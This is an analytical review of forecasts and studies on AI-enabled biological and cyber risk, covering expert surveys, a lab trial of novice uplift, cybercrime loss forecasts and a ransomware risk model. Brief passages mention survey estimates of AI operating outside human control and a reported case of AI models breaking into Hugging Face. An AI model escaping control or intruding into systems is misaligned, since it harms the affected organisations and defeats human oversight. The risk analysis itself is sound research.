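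Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. They estimated the risk for 2028, first with no special assumptions and then under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. Some further questions added safeguards. The table gives the main results from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

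| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67. If the risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

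The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. The package requires developers to keep the strongest models closed and make them hard to trick, and major economies to make DNA sellers screen orders and customers. The 0.4% therefore can't be credited to screening alone, the only part that the signatories of the June letter asked for. Part of the package may also no longer be possible, since anyone can download quite capable models. The 0.4% and 1.5% figures belong to different scenarios, although TIME presented them as a fall from 1.5% to 0.4%.

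The institute's chart of these results shows how precisely the study estimated each median, but not how much the answers varied. Later in 2025, the institute asked 77 people nearly the same question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

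### What a conditional forecast means

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast of how likely an epidemic would be if AI matched the virologists. It doesn't predict that AI will match them, and it doesn't mean that matching them would by itself make an epidemic five times as likely. Someone who learns that AI has passed a hard test early may raise their estimate because they conclude that AI is improving faster in general, including at things the test doesn't measure.

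A forecaster's conditional and unconditional answers have to fit together. Let *q* be the probability that AI matches the team by early 2026, the date that the scenario assumed, and let *r* be the risk of an epidemic if it does not. For a consistent forecaster who gave both of the median answers,

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be less than zero, *q* can't be more than 20%, so this forecaster must have thought that AI would probably not pass the test in time. (The two medians need not come from the same person, so this is only a rough guide to what the panel believed.) The low starting figure of 0.3% therefore depended partly on a mistaken expectation of slow progress in AI.

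### The test that AI passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. It has 279 questions about problems in virology experiments, 172 of which need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. Their writers tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could find online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI. The score may be low partly because a question can have several correct answers and the test-taker has to select all of them.

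In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 AI models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on this test. The best score on the questions without images rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists.

Participants in the forecasting study predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than the average expert. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then tested the teams and found that o3 had already matched the best one by April 2025, about two months after the last forecasts came in.

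The forecasts were badly wrong, which suggests that the experts did not know how good the models of the day already were. Superforecasters made the same mistake, so the error wasn't only due to biologists neglecting AI news. Part of it may also have come from misjudging the virologists. The institute measured their performance only after collecting the forecasts, so participants had to guess how well the teams would do, and they may not have expected experts to find the questions so hard.

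The timing error does not directly discredit the 1.5% estimate, because a biologist can be wrong about when AI will gain an ability and still be right about what terrorists could do with it. TIME combined the two findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline's conclusion would follow if the experts had kept their conditional estimates once the condition was met.

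The later survey gives some reason to doubt that the experts would have raised their forecast to 1.5%. By then o3 had been out for months, yet the median was 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the answers. But the two panels were different, and some people on the second may not have heard about the test. According to TIME, the institute plans to ask the original experts again, which would be a fairer check.

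### The laboratory trial

The conditional forecast also assumed that a model's test score is related to what people can achieve by using it. This is true of tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used this virology test among others, and reported that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. The one exception was a set of longer virology problems, on which novices scored about the same with or without AI.

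Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so that those in the AI group could make good use of the models.

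The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and almost no instructions. They had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but all the materials were low-risk and the tasks did not combine to make anything dangerous. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

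The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
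| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells (p = 0.059), where the difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

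The trial was too small to settle much more than this. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes no effect and a doubling, but excludes the fourfold gain that novices got in tasks done on a computer.

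This result weakens the link the forecasters had drawn between the test and an epidemic. The AI group had o3, the model that had matched the virologists on the test, but it did not enable them to do the core tasks. However, the trial covered only beginners, while the epidemic question also covered trained scientists, organised groups and states.

The trial could also have understated or overstated how much AI would help a real attacker. Unlike the participants, an attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, but could also work for longer than 156 hours and practise using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became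 more convinced that it would have helped them.

### The age of the models

Most of the models were already on sale in June 2025. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, when the trial was almost over. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, noted in a post for his employer, METR (2026), that four new leading models came out during it. He proposed running such trials about every six months. The cost is not prohibitive, since this one cost $1.9 million and he put the virology test at roughly $0.4 million.

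How far the results apply to today's models depends on why the mid-2025 ones helped so little. A better chatbot might change the outcome a lot if beginners failed because of wrong advice, but not much if they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently incorrect. They also found that newer models gave more accurate advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore turn out quite differently, at least for DNA assembly, where bad advice was a particular problem.

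### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Parry and colleagues report these medians:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
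| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how often the novices would succeed and how much AI would help them, but superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away. This order could be due to chance, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. However, when the analysts resampled the data at random, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time.

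The virologists erred mainly by overestimating novices. They thought nearly a third could do the work without AI, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard a procedure was to learn. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, the smallest factor among the forecasts in the table. Hong and colleagues' unplanned analysis gives the same estimate for the core tasks, though with a very wide range. The forecast factors are also a crude measure of what each person expected, because they come from dividing one group median by another. So superforecasters were better at predicting how many people would succeed, but the trial does not show that they understood AI's contribution better than virologists did.

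Before the trial, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had already favoured superforecasters over experts on biological risk. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a biological catastrophe was at about the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' estimates. The paper favoured them partly because people with lower estimates were better at predicting what other forecasters would say, and partly because of the record of earlier predictions, which it calls "scant". The trial adds another result in the superforecasters' favour, but skill at predicting the outcome of a two-month experiment with a clear end may not carry over to an event that has perhaps a 1-in-300 chance of happening in a given year.

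Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers for the 2025 figures, so the choice of forecaster also matters less than it did before. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of an earlier tournament, reports that both groups rated biology as less likely to cause a catastrophe than either AI or nuclear weapons.

### What they thought afterwards

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

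Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median forecast for the epidemic started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. The best and worst predictors of the trial did not differ much on the epidemic. Even these 15, who had a realistic idea of what novices can do in a laboratory, disagreed widely about the danger. The middle half of their first forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

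A fall of only a third is reasonable, even after such a surprising result. "Human-caused" included accidental laboratory leaks, which have nothing to do with whether a chatbot can teach a beginner. The trial also provided no evidence about states or experienced scientists.

The second round of answers covered a much narrower range than the first. Parry and colleagues think people moved closer to a consensus because they saw the real result and each other's forecasts, but the survey can't separate these two causes. If people mostly moved towards each other, as they may in a Delphi study, the forecasts would look more certain without being more accurate.

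The forecasters seem slightly overconfident in their next predictions. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and half of their answers lay between 6% and 7.5%, even though they had just overestimated the AI group's success rate in the original trial by a factor of five. For 2030 they expected 11%. Forecasters in the earlier study had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at virology questions, and if this panel made a similar mistake, its 2030 figure would be too low.

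They also forecast how their estimates would change if a future trial came out differently. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The tasks differ, but both panels seem to have thought that widespread laboratory skill would raise the risk about fourfold.

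### Who ran and paid for the studies

Active Site paid for the trial with grants from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder that supported the campaign for DNA screening, has reason to want the danger recognised. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests.

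This trial depended so heavily on AI companies that it is not fully an outside study by the definition used here. It is hard to say which result the companies would have preferred, because a large effect would have confirmed their warnings and made the models look powerful, while a small one weakens the case for regulating them. In any case, the researchers took good precautions against bias. They fixed their main measure before the trial began, and an outside statistician assigned people to groups. Funders with a say over publication could in principle have buried an unwelcome result, but this one was published even though it contradicted much of what the industry had been suggesting.

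The forecasting study had few obvious ties to AI developers, though the institute's summary does not name a funder. Its researchers did have professional stakes in the results. Seth Donoughe, a co-author, works at SecureBio, and the study made SecureBio's virology test look like an important warning sign. Another co-author, Philip Tetlock, is known for the research that identified superforecasters, so the institute also has a reason to be pleased when superforecasters do well. Parry and colleagues cautioned that they could not draw firm conclusions from one noisy result.

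The forecasting study and the trial also share contributors. Righetti co-wrote both, and Jon Sanders of SecureBio co-wrote the forecasting study, advised on the trial and worked on the reanalysis. This overlap is probably unavoidable in a small field, but it makes the forecasts and the trial less independent than if separate teams had produced them. Still, Righetti's involvement makes the trial's result more believable, because he was reporting evidence against an alarming forecast he had co-written.

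### Can 46 experts speak for biologists?

The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only 46, about 3%, finished. People who dismiss the subject are unlikely to give it that much time, so the panel may have been more worried than the people who declined. The institute also recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from think tanks in that field. Only eight of the 46 were laboratory biologists who did not also claim expertise in biosecurity. The panel's forecasts therefore can't establish what the median biologist thinks about AI and epidemics.

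The usual reply is that the institute wanted people who knew the subject and would spend hours on it. Most biologists have never had to think about how an attacker would work, so polling a sample of them would mainly record first impressions. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which weighs against the worry about alarmists, because they had qualified by predicting geopolitical events rather than by working in biosecurity. A baseline of 0.3% is also lower than one would expect from alarmists.

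This reply is reasonable, but the superforecasters are a weaker check than they seem. They are not virologists, and they probably relied on much the same published material as the experts. The second survey's identical median of 0.3% is some reassurance, although the same institute ran it and may have recruited some of the same people. Neither survey removes the 200-fold gap between the low and high answers. If most of the people who declined would have given low answers, a panel that included them could easily have a median several times smaller.

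A more representative panel might not be more accurate. The virologists in the second survey made the least accurate predictions of how beginners would do at the laboratory work, even though they knew that work best. A short survey of randomly chosen virologists would still be worth running, because it would show whether the field shares the biosecurity specialists' concern. To estimate the size of the risk, it would be more useful to ask them about particular steps a novice would have to complete, and then have novices try those steps.

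## Forecasts of cyber harm by experts, forecasters and security practitioners

Forecasts of cyber harm should be easier to check than forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic, which may take decades to prove right or wrong. Cyberattacks happen every day, and the FBI totals reported losses every year. Three recent efforts quantify AI-related cyber harm: a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, a survey of national-security practitioners, and a mathematical model of attacks such as ransomware.

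All three suggest that AI will help attackers, but they are much less clear about how much. The forecast that is easiest to check is largely about fraud.

### A major AI disaster by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the epidemic forecasts, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies, so some of them have a large financial stake in AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, is a co-author of the paper, so the panel is not just a project of people who expect the worst.

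The ninth round of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. The public's figure was 35%.

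The two thresholds in that question are far apart in severity. A single train crash can kill 50 people, whereas $100 billion is nearly five times all the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. The event also doesn't need an attacker, so someone could answer 62% while thinking mainly of a faulty controller in a power grid. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, with transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. An AI-assisted biological attack would presumably count as deliberate weaponisation, so the forecasters seem to have thought that a cyberattack was the likelier route to harm on this scale.

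Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. They also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently on the same condition. On that reading, the experts' medians imply a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi panel's mean for weapons and cyberattacks alone was 21% by 2030, even though its definition of a catastrophe required either a million deaths, compared with LEAP's 50, or the same $100 billion. LEAP's question is broader and should have produced the higher number. The Delphi figure is probably higher partly because it is a mean rather than a median. The Delphi study also counted more kinds of harm.

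The threshold matters even more in another LEAP question, about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For 2050, the median expert put the probability at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The panel thinks an AI disaster is more likely than not if "disaster" means 50 deaths, but unlikely if it means about 800 million.

The institute's summary does not break the answers down by employer, so it can't show whether panellists from AI companies were more worried than the others. The superforecasters provide a partial comparison, because they were not chosen for working in AI. Their median was higher than the experts', which is some evidence that industry staff did not push up the 62%. However, nobody has much of a record of predicting events 24 years ahead.

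### The cost of cybercrime

The same round included a question with an official yardstick. In 2025, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI. The institute asked what that figure would be in later years in two different worlds. In the slow-progress world, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress world, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts:

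| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that losses in 2031 will be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, but both forecasts are modest compared with recent growth. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and doubled over the next three years. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, which is more than the median forecast for the rapid-progress world, where AI outperforms the best humans. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in that world would be $93 billion or more.

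They may have expected defences to improve, thought the growth since 2022 was unusual, or simply not extended the trend. The laboratory trial showed that forecasters can overestimate how much AI helps attackers, but here the risk may be that they underestimate it.

The FBI's total is an imperfect measure of cyber-offence risk. Many respondents expected the losses to come mainly from deception, through deepfakes and messages that AI tailors to each victim. Such scams count toward the total even when nobody attacks a computer, as when a pensioner sends money to an AI-cloned voice. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a week, however, might add little to the total, because much of the harm falls on patients.

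### What national-security practitioners expect

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent had ten years of government experience. The survey had more than 70 questions, on subjects from military planning to nuclear weapons, and the institute kept individual answers confidential.

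Most of these people have probably never been paid by an AI developer, though some may work for contractors that sell AI to the government. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who choose that work may be more worried than other officials. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a project partner. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

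The results for cyber and biological risk have a similar shape:

| | Cyber | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI could help most | Defending computer systems | Watching for dangerous pathogens |
| Main concern | Attackers will benefit before defenders do | AI lowers the barrier to misuse faster than defences can improve |

In both fields, the practitioners expected defenders to fall behind, at least for a time. This agrees with the August letter's warning and with Rescorla's gloomier view that flaws take too long to fix. But people who agree that attackers will benefit first may expect defenders to take very different amounts of time to catch up. A six-month lead would be a problem for security teams, while a ten-year lead could change which services a country is willing to put online. The respondents thought the biggest gaps in defence were institutional, including slow responses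 and poor coordination, so better AI tools would not necessarily shorten the delay.

When they ranked the threats that advanced AI poses to the United States, 72% put "adversarial misuse" in their top three. Respondents were specifically concerned that adversaries' AI could erode American technological superiority, and 54% thought that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The danger from a rival state with its own laboratories is very different from the danger of a novice using a chatbot, so this is weaker support for the companies' warnings than it first appears. In the same ranking, 39% chose cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves.

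Practitioners differed widely on how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. LEAP's median expert gave 1% to 5% for the same date. These results may be consistent, because the practitioners' median could also be far below 10%, and the two surveys may have defined catastrophe differently.

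The two projects also overlap. Two of the survey report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and one of them, Bridget Williams, led the study of epidemic forecasts. A small group of researchers has therefore shaped much of the evidence on what experts expect from AI misuse. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have influenced the answers.

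### Building a risk from four numbers

When experts each give only a single probability of disaster, readers cannot tell why the estimates differ. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by splitting each risk into parts. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, led the work, and the co-authors include staff of RAND, universities and security companies such as Cisco. The team modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state.

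Each model multiplies four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. The result is the expected loss in a year. One model covers gangs of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without any help from AI, the team's best estimates were:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

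In other words, the gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, about 128 of them succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million on average. About $650,000 of that is recovery. The rest is ransom, which averages $165,000 across all victims because only about 30% pay, and those who do pay around $550,000.

The success rate also comes from multiplication. An attack has nine uncertain steps, and the gang has to complete all of them. The team estimated the chance of completing each step at between 50% and 90%, and multiplying the nine estimates gives a 6.4% chance of completing them all.

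The model also shows how small gains can add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI increased each of the four numbers by half:

| | Without AI | With each number half as large again |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $518 million |

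No single change in the table is large, but together they make the expected loss five times as high. An expert who considered only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

The inputs are rough. To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals that use rented ransomware in attacks, then narrowed them by size, target and method to about ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. For the number of attempts, they got 150 from the hours an attack takes, 350 from records of past attacks and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Before accounting for AI, the expected loss would be about $4 million a year if both numbers were at the bottom of their ranges and about $1 billion if both were at the top, a 250-fold range.

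### Why experts disagreed about quantities

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used a small Delphi study. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the ransomware model. They estimated each number assuming that AI could solve a particular hacking task from a published test, then repeated this for harder tasks. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, they answered again.

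The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about the chance of completing each step. As the tasks got harder, the experts disagreed more about the quantities but not about the probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because a probability can't be higher than 100%. If a gang already completes a step 60% of the time, even perfect AI can make success at most 1.67 times as likely. Making all nine steps certain would raise the overall success rate about 16-fold. The number of gangs has no such limit, so one expert can imagine 12 and another 200.

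The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back, so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation. Some thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, because criminals also need money and a reputation. One well-known operation, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to manage without such connections, especially in countries with weak policing. The experts also disagreed about how many attacks gangs would attempt. AI could save a gang a lot of time, but a gang that attacks more often is also more likely to attract the police. A model's score on a hacking test does little to settle these disagreements about how criminals behave.

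Some experts answered less carefully than others. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Among the experts whose answers were far from the group's average, some said they were unsure and others were quite confident. With only nine experts, one such answer can noticeably change the result.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the team replaced human experts with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. For ransomware, where the team could compare the two, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Its answers also varied less, but this is poor evidence of agreement because the same model produced all five sets of answers, an extreme case of correlated judgements. Anthropic's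 financial stake doesn't seem to have inflated the risk estimates, because the simulated answers implied a much smaller increase in risk than the human ones.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. It decreased the expected loss in the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, which may partly reflect how the simulated experts described their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues also left out any new defences and assumed that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their list of questions for experts to answer is more useful, starting with whether AI is bringing new gangs into cybercrime.

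### Why cyber forecasts can be checked sooner

Researchers can compare parts of a cyber model with real data almost immediately. In the ransomware example, the ten gangs collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned about as much per person, the worldwide total would be around $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are close enough to make a tenfold error in the overall scale less likely, but they don't prove that each input is right, because errors in two of them could cancel out.

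Forecasts of change are also easier to test when events are frequent. If 128 attacks succeed in a typical year, chance alone would usually move the number by about 11 in either direction, so a 50% increase, to 192, would stand out within a year. Real attacks come in waves, however, so the true variation is larger. By contrast, a decade would probably pass without an epidemic whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%, so ten years without one would be only slight evidence for the lower figure.

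LEAP's forecasts can first be tested in 2027, when the FBI is due to publish its total for 2026. The median forecasts were $25 billion and $31 billion, so a total of $22 billion or $45 billion would show that the experts had misjudged the near future. The August letter's prediction of "far more widespread" attacks can't be tested in this way.

However, a correct total would not show how much AI had contributed. Losses can rise because criminals use AI, because more victims report crimes or because a few companies suffer unusually expensive attacks. LEAP's 52% gap is especially hard to verify because it compares losses under rapid and slow AI progress. If progress is rapid and losses reach $70 billion, nobody will know what they would have been under slow progress.

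The counts are also unreliable. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and many of the figures come from companies that sell protection against attacks. Murray and colleagues found one estimate of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts for each of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were carrying out such attacks. The estimate probably includes every malicious email or automated scan. Estimates of the average ransom ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million.

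Even a well-defined forecasting question can exclude an event very close to the one it describes. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The institute decided that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

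Cyber forecasts also lose their advantage for the worst cases. An attack that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion would be rare, and forecasters could wait as long for one as for an epidemic. A good record of predicting the FBI's annual totals would show that they understand ordinary cybercrime, but that may do little to help them estimate the chance that someone shuts down a national power grid.

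## Expert reviews that weigh the evidence differently

Expert reviewers have to explain their reasoning, so their disagreements are easier to trace than those of forecasters, who can give a probability without saying which studies led to it. In 2025, several groups of experts reviewed research on AI and biological weapons and reached conclusions that seem opposed. Much of the difference arises because they were judging different kinds of AI. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people can learn laboratory skills from text.

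That dispute does not divide companies from outsiders. Employees of AI developers have helped write sceptical papers as well as warnings.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The broadest review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that governments set up at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led a team of more than 30 people, and none of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer. An advisory panel of government nominees gave technical feedback, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute helped run the project. Eighteen companies also commented on a draft.

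Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any reference that came from a for-profit AI company or had most of its authors at one, so readers can see where the outside experts depend on the industry. They give four references for the claim that state-linked groups use AI to improve their hacking, and all four have asterisks.

On cyberattacks, they found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI, but could not tell whether this had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. Attacks may seem to be rising partly because detection has improved. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, while its role in stealing data and passwords appeared limited. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, but they covered research published before December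 2025, so that statement predates Mythos Preview and the FBI's warning about autonomous tools.

On biology, Bengio and colleagues found that AI models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that how much this changes the risk is very uncertain. They called the evidence on uplift "mixed". Earlier studies had found small effects or none, while a newer one found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. One caveat is that the newer study comes from Anthropic's own documentation for its Claude Opus 4 model. Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies to confirm the result. One appeared the same month, the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure. Its result was less alarming than Anthropic's, but the tasks differed, so both can be right.

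The review gives no count of how many experts hold each view. The biology chapter attributes both the doubts about novices and the opposing view, that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does, to "some experts", whom readers can identify only by following the references. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. He was blunter in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that people could not be "in total denial" now that empirical evidence was appearing.

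The disclaimer matters because the contributors include well-known doubters. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich were senior advisers. Dietterich had refused to answer the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their participation suggests that they thought the exercise worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they agree with every conclusion.

### Two verdicts on biology in 2025

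The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, looked at a narrower subject. At the request of the Department of Defense, a committee assessed AI-enabled biological tools. Researchers train these models on biological data, such as protein structures, and use them to predict or design molecules. They are different from chatbots. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives a separate verdict on each of three harmful uses:

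| Use | What the tools could do in 2025 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other single molecules | Already possible | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Could model some specific features | Too little data to predict how a whole pathogen behaves |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Not possible | Would be the largest AI-driven increase in pandemic risk |

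The committee's main reason was a lack of data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. The committee knew of no comparable dataset for training a model to design a virus. How severe a disease is and how easily it spreads also depend on many interactions between a pathogen and its host, which the tools could not model well. Even with a good design, someone would have to make the pathogen and test it.

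The committee did not assume that these limits would last. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. For example, if researchers compile data that clearly link viral sequences to disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can use the data to design more harmful viruses.

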